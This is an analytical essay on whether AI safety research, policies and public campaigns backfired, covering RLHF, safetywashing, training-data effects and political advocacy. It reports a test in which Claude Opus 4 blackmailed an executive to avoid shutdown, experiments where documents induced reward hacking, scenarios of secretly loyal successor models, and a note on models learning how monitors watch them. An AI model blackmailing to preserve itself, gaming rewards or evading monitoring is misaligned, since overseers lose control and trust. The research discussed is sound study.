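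Anthropic's policy provides another possible test. The company has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are clearly more effective, if it can do so at a similar cost. Each time it does, it will be admitting that a rival was ahead on safety. It could also write down now what OpenAI would have to do to earn its trust. Otherwise Anthropic could always dismiss a concession by OpenAI as self-interested, since every company's proposals are partly self-interested.

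Even if Anthropic is the safest company, justifying its speed requires evidence about how its rivals react. The delay until January offers a small test. If OpenAI and Google also slow down, that would suggest rivals follow Anthropic's example on pace as well as on safeguards. If they use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic's argument against pausing alone looks stronger. A single delay can't settle the question, because the other companies have many reasons to change their schedules.

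### Did it backfire?

Anthropic meets the first of the three conditions for a backfire about as well as any company could. Amodei was working on AI's risks five years before he helped found Anthropic, and he was right that AI would become powerful and that others would build it. Nobody can yet say whether he was right about the danger of catastrophe.

Anthropic's founders also acted because of what they predicted. Personal conflict played some part, but the fear of careless development explains why they left OpenAI, whom they hired and what they published. The evidence of motive is much clearer than it is for OpenAI's founders, who might well have built AI without that fear.

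Anthropic's founders wanted to lower the overall risk from AI, and it is still unclear whether they have raised it instead. Anthropic has probably both improved other companies' safety policies and made the race faster. Weighing these effects would require knowing how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of Anthropic, and how much those policies will restrain companies when a safeguard becomes very expensive. The answer also depends on what Anthropic does next. It could still use its lead over its rivals for a long delay at a dangerous moment, but so far it has given up about six weeks of that lead.

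## Can safety research and safety writing make AI systems more dangerous?

Critics suspect that AI safety work has backfired in two ways. Safety researchers invent techniques that companies put into products, which may have made AI profitable sooner. They also publish predictions of how AI might deceive or rebel, and companies later train new models on that text, which may have taught the models to misbehave.

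### How people's preferences train a model

Critics most often mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newly trained language model only continues text in a plausible way, so it may follow a question with more questions. RLHF trains it to give the kind of answer people like. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

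1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to score answers in a way that matched the rankings.
3. The first model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and an algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

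If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of three points means a 95% chance. Once trained to make these predictions, the reward model can score far more answers than 40 people could. But it learns what looks good to people, including any mistakes they fail to notice.

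The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Starting in 2017, Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI as a way to make AI safer. He thought the simplest plausible way to control an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't always judge an action's consequences and an AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But most researchers he spoke to thought the basic method was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. He hoped a working version would change that. His manager,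 Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first project instead of simulated feedback.

RLHF worked, and it also made a better product. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, so the contractors were largely teaching the model to do what customers wanted. OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

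### Days, weeks or a race

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't study how RLHF fails on harder problems until somebody has built it, and that more ambitious plans, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, need much of the same machinery. He thought the downside was small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF soon anyway. His "wild guess" was that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

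One critic replied that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. By the critic's estimate, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had as much effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and it employed many of the same people. The critic also objected that RLHF researchers could hardly excuse the harms of their work by saying that it would have happened anyway, because they had previously justified it by saying that it might not happen without them.

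Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that the value came from doing it sooner. This is consistent, but if getting RLHF a year early counts as a benefit to safety research, then getting a commercial chatbot a year early has to count as a harm.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they had seemed to once they compared figures. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that and guessed that the increase might bring AGI forward by a week or two. He thought AGI would come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought the investment ChatGPT brought in did perhaps three to five times as much harm per dollar as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. That would raise the estimate of one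 or two weeks to between three and ten.

Christiano and the critic still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format and easy public access. The critic pointed to Sydney, the chatbot for Microsoft's search engine Bing, which behaved aggressively towards users. But the claim that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF was only an outside observer's guess. The InstructGPT experiments offer better evidence. Contractors preferred the RLHF model to one trained only by imitation about 73% of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with a few worked examples about 71% of the time. This suggests that imitation added little to careful prompting, and that RLHF added a good deal more. The results favour the critic, though a larger set of good answers to imitate might have narrowed the gap.

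RLHF probably sped up AI, by weeks rather than years if these guesses are roughly right. Christiano aimed to make AI safer, not to slow it down, so losing a few weeks would be a backfire only if the loss outweighed what researchers learned from having RLHF early. The critic's more serious worry is that ChatGPT made companies compete harder, and neither side could express that effect in weeks.

### Safety tests that reward capability

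Christiano himself warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for the same confusion in safety tests. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varies most from model to model. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

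| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −46% |
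| Sycophancy | Avoids echoing the user's own opinions | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so it would be harder for a company to use a larger model to claim progress on that test.

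Given these correlations, a funder who rewards high scores on such tests may be paying for ordinary capability work. But the correlations come from comparing different models, so they don't show that safety research makes AI more capable. A method that raises one model's TruthfulQA score might leave its other abilities unchanged.

The models in the study, such as Llama 3 70B, are now far behind the leading models, and later researchers have moved on to agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a catalogue of 40 agent-safety tests. Its compilers ran 12 models through four of the tests and found little agreement between the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also explains why capability and safety are hard to separate. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but it could also help design a weapon, which GPT-2 cannot do.

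### Solving the problems that everyone can see

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that even research that improves safety without adding capability could backfire. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or easy to overlook. They are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while they can see that a legible problem is unsolved, but they may go ahead without noticing an illegible one. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, working on legible problems has "low or even negative expected value".

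Suppose researchers will solve a legible problem in five years and an illegible one in eight, and companies will release a dangerous AI as soon as the legible one is solved. If extra effort solves the legible problem in three years, companies release the AI two years earlier, when the illegible problem is still five years from a solution instead of three. But if competition would push companies to release the AI in three years anyway, the extra effort does not bring the release forward, and it removes one of the two dangers.

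Dai's argument therefore depends on whether visible problems delay releases. RLHF fits the argument fairly well, because earlier chatbots were notorious for saying offensive things and RLHF made it easier to release one to the public. Other cases fit less well. For example, when Anthropic assessed its Claude 4 models during training in 2025, it found that they sometimes took harmful actions in tests, including blackmail, but it still released them. Leaders might wait longer if a failure could cause a catastrophe, but several of Dai's readers doubted even that, since a company that waits may lose to one that doesn't.

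Many of the problems Dai lists in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* are more about society or philosophy than engineering, such as the concentration of power after AGI and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. Dai recommends making such problems legible, which gives leaders a new reason to wait. But Dai thinks that once everybody understands a problem, solving it can go from helpful to harmful if other problems are still hidden. One reader pointed out that problems usually become legible by degrees, and that trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to explain it.

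### Predictions as training data

Safety writing can also affect AI without persuading any person. A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text (pretraining), and developers then shape its behaviour with RLHF and other methods (post-training). The pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about AIs that deceive their makers. If a model learns from them that AIs behave this way, and then plays the part of an AI, the prediction helps cause the behaviour it describes, much as a bank's forecast that borrowers will default can push them into default.

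Anthropic tested this in early 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by violating the intent of its task. They had a Claude model write two sets of documents. One set described a fictional world in which Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and the other described one in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The sets came to about 150 million and 92 million tokens, respectively (a token is a word or part of a word).

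The researchers gave pretrained models further training on one set or the other. They did not disclose the models' sizes, but in the largest of a series of four, reward hacking rose from 4.7% of responses to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In a separate model from Anthropic's small Haiku line, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The documents about hacking did not increase reward hacking in the second-largest model in the series, and nobody knew why.

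Realistic post-training removed most of the damage. Attempts to cheat on programming tasks by overwriting the test, already rare, fell to about zero. Small increases in other kinds of reward hacking remained, though some may have been due to chance. But another experiment suggests that the effect can persist in models that seem well behaved. The researchers trained models that seemed well behaved after post-training on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those previously trained on the documents about reward hacking reasoned much more often about how to get reward.

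### Changing what a model learns from the start

Hu and colleagues added a large amount of text at the end of pretraining, which is not how safety writing normally enters training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining*. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures, replacing about 9% of the documents. Other versions used the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AIs faced a hard choice and behaved badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

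The researchers then gave each model questions that described a short situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned (not what people intended). They generated the questions from safety writing, including the *AI 2027* scenario. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make the new model loyal to the old one. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

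| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AI behaviour added only at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good AI behaviour added only at the very end | 1% | 15% |

Ordinary discussion of AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points before post-training, but by only four afterwards. Text about bad behaviour did lasting harm when it came at the very end of pretraining, but when the same kind of text appeared throughout pretraining, the final model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a lot about bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. Most real safety writing is scattered across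 the web, so the model that saw such text throughout pretraining is probably the closer comparison.

Random choice would produce a misaligned answer half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% looks more like the lack of a consistent tendency than a shift towards misalignment. The 74% is much harder to explain as random choice. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, adding documents about AI behaving badly throughout pretraining made no difference to the results before post-training, while adding documents about good behaviour still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%.

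The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from safety research, because the filter removed news, fiction and research together. Nobody has tested a model that lacks only the research.

### Do these results apply to the leading models?

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Claude Opus 4 monitored the email of a fictional company, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Claude discovered that the executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and used this to blackmail the executive. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause for Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model did not act on its own using software tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations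 the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction.

Some evidence supported this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the model were playing a stock character. Training an experimental model on both documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the gains from documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

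But a remedy can work without revealing the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether removing science fiction or safety research from pretraining would stop the blackmail. Some headlines stated the cause with much more certainty than the evidence supports, such as the one on Leistner's (2026) report, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*.

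The leading models are far larger than the ones Tice and colleagues trained and go through much more post-training, including kinds of reinforcement learning that the experiment left out. More post-training might erase the effect of the text, but larger models might absorb more from it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning about reward increased most in the larger models. For now, the experiments show that writing about AI can change how a model behaves, but not that safety writing has made any leading model more dangerous. Anthropic's later models, from Claude Opus 4.5 on, scored zero on the blackmail tests, so the company could correct this problem without anyone withdrawing a book or paper.

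### Filter, add or keep quiet

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding favourable text worked much better than filtering. A developer can add it late in training, with about 500 million tokens, instead of retraining the whole model. Combining the two methods did not clearly help after post-training. Models trained on the added text scored two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues got good results from documents about specific dilemmas and poor ones from general fiction about kind AIs, although stories did help Anthropic's larger models.

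Training a model on favourable text could still hide a problem. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations much like their blackmail test, it did better on that test but not on a broader check of its behaviour. Text that explained *why* an action was right worked better.

Filtering makes more sense for practical know-how. A model that has learned exactly how developers monitor its reasoning might work out when they are watching, and training it on stories about honest AIs would not remove that knowledge. Tice and colleagues therefore suggest removing such details even if developers leave most discussion of AI in the training data.

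Publishing less is the hardest remedy to justify. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a response to Hu and colleagues' study, advises researchers to limit public discussion of threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, and to share the rest openly. This narrow exception may be sensible where a description would work as instructions. But publishing less would do little to improve models' general behaviour, because one author's essay is a tiny fraction of the training text and the films and novels would still be there. Researchers also need published safety writing. Tice and colleagues drew on it for the scenarios in the documents that made their models behave better.

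## Have public warnings and campaigns helped or hurt?

For years, much of the AI safety community avoided publicity and talked mainly to researchers, executives and officials. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, this was partly because its members feared that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. From 2023, many of them went public anyway, signing open letters, publishing forecasts for a general audience, campaigning for laws and eventually paying for political advertising.

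A true warning could backfire in at least four ways:

| The warning... | How it does harm | Main suspected case |
|---|---|---|
| advertises the prize | People who hear that AI will be powerful hurry to build it or invest in it | *Situational Awareness* |
| frames events as a race | Governments hurry because they expect their rivals to | *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* |
| wears out its audience | People stop listening when the danger does not arrive on time | *AI 2027* |
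| rouses opponents | Companies and donors who dislike regulation organise against it | The California bill SB 1047 |

### Readers who want the prize

People who warn about powerful AI say both that it will be powerful and that it will be dangerous. Suppose an investor can put 2 units of money into an AI company, which will pay back 10 if AI becomes powerful without a disaster and nothing otherwise. The investor first sees a 10% chance that AI becomes powerful and, if it does, a 5% chance of disaster. The expected payment is 0.1 × 0.95 × 10, or 0.95, so the investor stays out. A persuasive warning raises the two chances to 30% and 20%. The expected payment becomes 0.3 × 0.8 × 10, or 2.4, so the investor buys. The investor now sees a 6% overall chance of disaster, twelve times the earlier 0.5%, and is paying for the technology that might cause it. The warning would have kept the investor out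 only if they counted a disaster as a personal loss of about 7 units or more.

*Situational Awareness* comes closest to a real example. Aschenbrenner published the 165-page essay in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, and launched a hedge fund of the same name alongside it. Fortune (2025) quotes him telling an interviewer that if markets took account of AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". Technology founders, investors and national security officials passed the essay around, and Ivanka Trump praised it online. Several well-known technology investors put up the fund's first money. Some safety researchers felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch.

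By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. It later reached $45 billion, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). In July 2026 AI shares fell sharply, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell most of its public holdings at a discount. It survived with about $10 billion.

A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that a fund of this size is "meaningfully providing capital" to AI, but that probably overstates its effect. The fund was set up to trade shares on public markets, where the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. Heavy buying can still raise share prices, which makes it cheaper for companies to raise more money, and the fund also held a stake in Anthropic. But much of the $45 billion was profit, since the fund had gained 439% in 2026 before the crash, according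 to *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026). Prajan also quotes a New Yorker article's finding that spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the US defence budget, as Aschenbrenner predicted, and one fund can explain very little of that spending. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the essay's ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories, so investors would probably have heard them from someone else before long.

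In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory agreed to stop, and in July Musk announced a new competitor, xAI. The letter does not appear to have prompted him to start the company, since he had registered it on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. At the launch he said he would pause AI if he could but did not think it realistic. Altman had given him much the same reasoning in 2015.

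The letter did not lead to a pause, and Musk's signature made it easy for critics to say that the signers only wanted time to catch up. But on this evidence the letter did not backfire, because nothing suggests that it made any laboratory go faster.

### The race with China

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In July 2025 the White House declared in its AI Action Plan that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*).

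The former strategist told Fortune that many effective altruists were annoyed with Aschenbrenner for promoting a story about a race that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Scott Aaronson, who had called the essay extraordinary, worried that officials who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use it whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Aschenbrenner declined to comment for the article. His friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, defended the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to earn a credible voice in finance by betting on his own forecast.

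The essay partly answers the charge about racing by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model supports this when the lead is large. But the essay also gives Chinese officials who read it an equally good reason to close the gap.

American officials already saw AI as a contest with China before Aschenbrenner wrote about it. In 2021 a national commission urged the United States to win the competition in AI, and the government restricted chip exports the following year. Companies have their own reasons to repeat the story. In Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), Shahid Khan Naeem argues that Silicon Valley uses fear of China to protect itself from regulation. Aschenbrenner probably did more to convince officials that reaching AGI first would decide the contest than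 that the contest existed. That could matter a good deal, because states have more reason to cut corners when they think a small lead will be decisive.

Even so, *Situational Awareness* is a poor example of a backfire, because Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to treat AGI as a national contest, and it has moved in that direction. Safety researchers who wanted less racing may be worse off as a result, but he was not acting on their behalf.

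*AI 2027* is a better test, because Kokotajlo and colleagues did not want the race they described. They wrote that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation", and in a footnote they denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped the events would not happen. These statements answer any suspicion about their motives, but they don't establish how the scenario affected readers. A forecast meant as a warning could still move readers to race.

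Nearly a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Later that month Douthat also interviewed Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the scenario.

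Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and he worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might be enslaved to AI that China controlled. Kokotajlo and colleagues intended a different lesson. In one ending of their scenario, humanity loses control because the American company keeps racing, and in the other it survives because the company slows down.

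*AI 2027* may have moved Vice President Vance a little in the direction its writers wanted. In an interview, he treated a pause as an open question, which was surprising because three months earlier he had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. Some critics concluded that the scenario had failed with Vance, its most powerful reader, but an American vice president would have worried about China anyway. One answer in an interview is thin evidence either way.

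The timing of their advice may have been a bigger mistake. In April 2025 they published a gripping story about a race, but no policy programme. A full proposal followed 15 months later. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, under a deal in which the United States and China would check each other's compliance. Before the proposal came out, readers who found the story convincing had to supply their own remedy, and the most familiar one in Washington was to win the race.

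### When the date moves

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later during 2025, and newspapers reported the change. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry. Marcus added that the country had built its AI policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it.

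The anger came partly from the title, because 2027 was only the forecast's most likely single year. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and all earlier years 10% between them. The chance that 2027 ended without AGI would then be 75%. Naming a scenario after such a year is likely to disappoint people. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

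If the audience had tired of warnings, it recovered quickly. AI progress picked up in 2026, and by July Axios was reporting that the Trump administration had just come around to the idea of AI safety. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). The damage to his credibility might have lasted much longer if progress had stayed slow.

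### Did the campaigners ignore their own forecasts?

In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the AI safety community made accurate predictions but used them badly. In 2023 its members had pushed for rules that suited the politics and technology of the time, although their own forecasts implied that both would soon change. Leicht blames a shortage of people who turn forecasts into political strategy. His four examples support his argument to different degrees.

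The AI summits best fit the pattern of accurate predictions leading to an intervention that backfired. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in Britain and agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The February 2025 summit in Paris, which France called the AI Action Summit, concentrated on investment and opportunity, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing declaration. Leicht thinks the campaigners should have seen that governments would care less about safety once AI became economically valuable. This criticism seems fair, because the campaigners had predicted that value themselves. But before the tone changed, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish policies for handling dangerous models.

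The second example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made companies report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Leicht attributes this to safety advocates having tied themselves too closely to one party. That may have contributed, since the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order. But Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, on many subjects, and any president can undo a predecessor's order, so a more bipartisan campaign might not have saved this one.

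California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophes if training a model cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

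Leicht attributes the veto partly to the growing imprecision of compute thresholds. He is right that fixed thresholds become less precise as algorithms improve. If better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations in one year can be matched two years later with only about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a fixed threshold would miss the later model. But the bill hardly ignored good forecasts. Cotra's Bio Anchors, the best-known forecast of the time, assumed gains of about 30% a year, which would have lowered the requirement only to 5.9 × 10²⁵ over the same two years. The bill also allowed a state agency to change the compute threshold starting in 2027.

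It is harder for Leicht to explain why Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, and the main difference is that it requires much less of companies. This suggests that the cost to companies, and the lobbying that came with it, did more to defeat SB 1047 than the threshold did.

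Leicht's last example is that advocates exaggerated how much harm people could do with the AI of the time. He thinks the advocates overlooked that companies had good reasons to make their products fairly hard to misuse, and he thinks the advocates lost credibility when the harm did not appear. This is plausible, but he gives no measure of how much credibility they lost or with whom.

Leicht seems right that the campaigners planned badly for a changing world, but less right that they already had the forecasts they needed. They had good forecasts of the technology, but they needed to know how governors, presidents and companies would respond to a particular bill or order, and AI forecasters have a much weaker record on such questions.

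Some of these campaigns failed and others partly succeeded, but none clearly left regulation less likely than if nobody had campaigned. Revoking Biden's order returned federal policy roughly to where it had been before. The veto of SB 1047 meant that California got a weaker law, SB 53, a year later, but the state had previously had no such law.

### Opponents with money

The countermeasures that the campaigns provoked are better candidates for a backfire. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Had it become law, it would have left the campaigners worse off than before, with Congress offering no rules and most state rules banned. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Safety advocates had joined a broad alliance against it that included child safety groups, labour unions and right-wing populists.

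In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups opposed to strict regulation. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Transformer, by spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and said it had actually raised $140 million. Advocates of regulation built a rival network, Public First, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

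The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that both sides spent "absurd sums" and that even $19 million for Bores was not enough. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. The money gave Bores national attention, but it is hard to tell whether it changed the result.

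Leicht is more worried about politicians who watched the contest without taking part. He writes that it was scaring candidates away from the subject of AI, and that congressional leaders were encouraging their members to take no position on it before the November 2026 elections. If that lasts, the spending could make federal regulation less likely even where advocates win. Leicht also points out that a small, recognisable group of donors is an easy target, because opponents can derail its efforts for a fraction of what it spends.

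Alliances can create a similar problem. In mid-2026 two members of Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed a draft federal law that would apply the strictest state rules on frontier AI nationwide and fund the federal centre that tests AI models. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht suspects that the group's allies from the 2025 fight would never have accepted such a trade.

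Leicht admits he liked the draft and doubts it could have passed anyway. The group may also be right that growing public concern will make a better law possible later. But if Congress overrides the states without adopting strong national rules, rejecting this deal will look like a serious mistake.

Safety campaigns probably caused only part of the industry's spending. Companies usually fight rules that would cost them money, and states were also writing laws about deepfakes, discrimination and children's use of chatbots, so some organised opposition would have appeared even if nobody had mentioned extinction. It would probably have been smaller, and companies would have had less reason to single out Bores. The $140 million spent on opposition may also be a sign that the campaigns had become a real threat.

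### Does talk of danger sell AI?

Some critics think that AI companies benefit from warnings and want people to hear them. Marcus called works like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, since investors will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. Critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, or helps large companies get rules that only they can afford to follow.

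Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) replied in October that all these stories are "clearly false". Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he was also defending himself. One of his arguments is that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Some people have also risked money to speak freely. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

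Alexander's other main argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when OpenAI did not exist and he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped to get AI developers to cooperate so that safety would not suffer in a race. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

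This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell products, but weaker evidence about how they use the warnings now. Someone can sincerely fear AI and still benefit when investors hear about its power. Aschenbrenner published a warning and sold an investment alongside it.

The theory that companies want strict rules also fits badly with what some of them fund. If OpenAI's leaders hoped that regulation would shut out smaller rivals, it would be odd for Brockman to fund a campaign against it. Bores makes a different, better-supported complaint. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he observes that technology companies have long said one thing in public while their lobbyists worked for the opposite, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that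 resists such rules may still be honest about the danger they are meant to address.

### What the warnings may have achieved

Americans have become hostile to AI. Transformer reported that in an NBC News poll from early 2026, net opinion of AI was worse than net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Campaigners caused little of this hostility. In a 2025 survey, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, while jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked relatively high. A march in San Francisco in March 2026 that called on companies to stop racing drew a couple of hundred people at most.

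Public anger is not always useful to campaigners either. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk and posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, a campaign against AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. One attack does not show that warnings generally lead to violence, and Transformer notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to many attacks on oil executives. But a movement that tells people everyone may die has to expect a few of them to conclude that violence is justified.

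The government institutes that test AI models are a more solid achievement. Britain and the United States both announced theirs in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit and after a year of public warnings from prominent scientists. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed governments, so the warnings were not the only cause. Still, governments would not have learned from a new chatbot alone that they should hire people who can test for dangerous abilities, and safety researchers were ready with that advice. Both institutes survived a change of government, although both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025.

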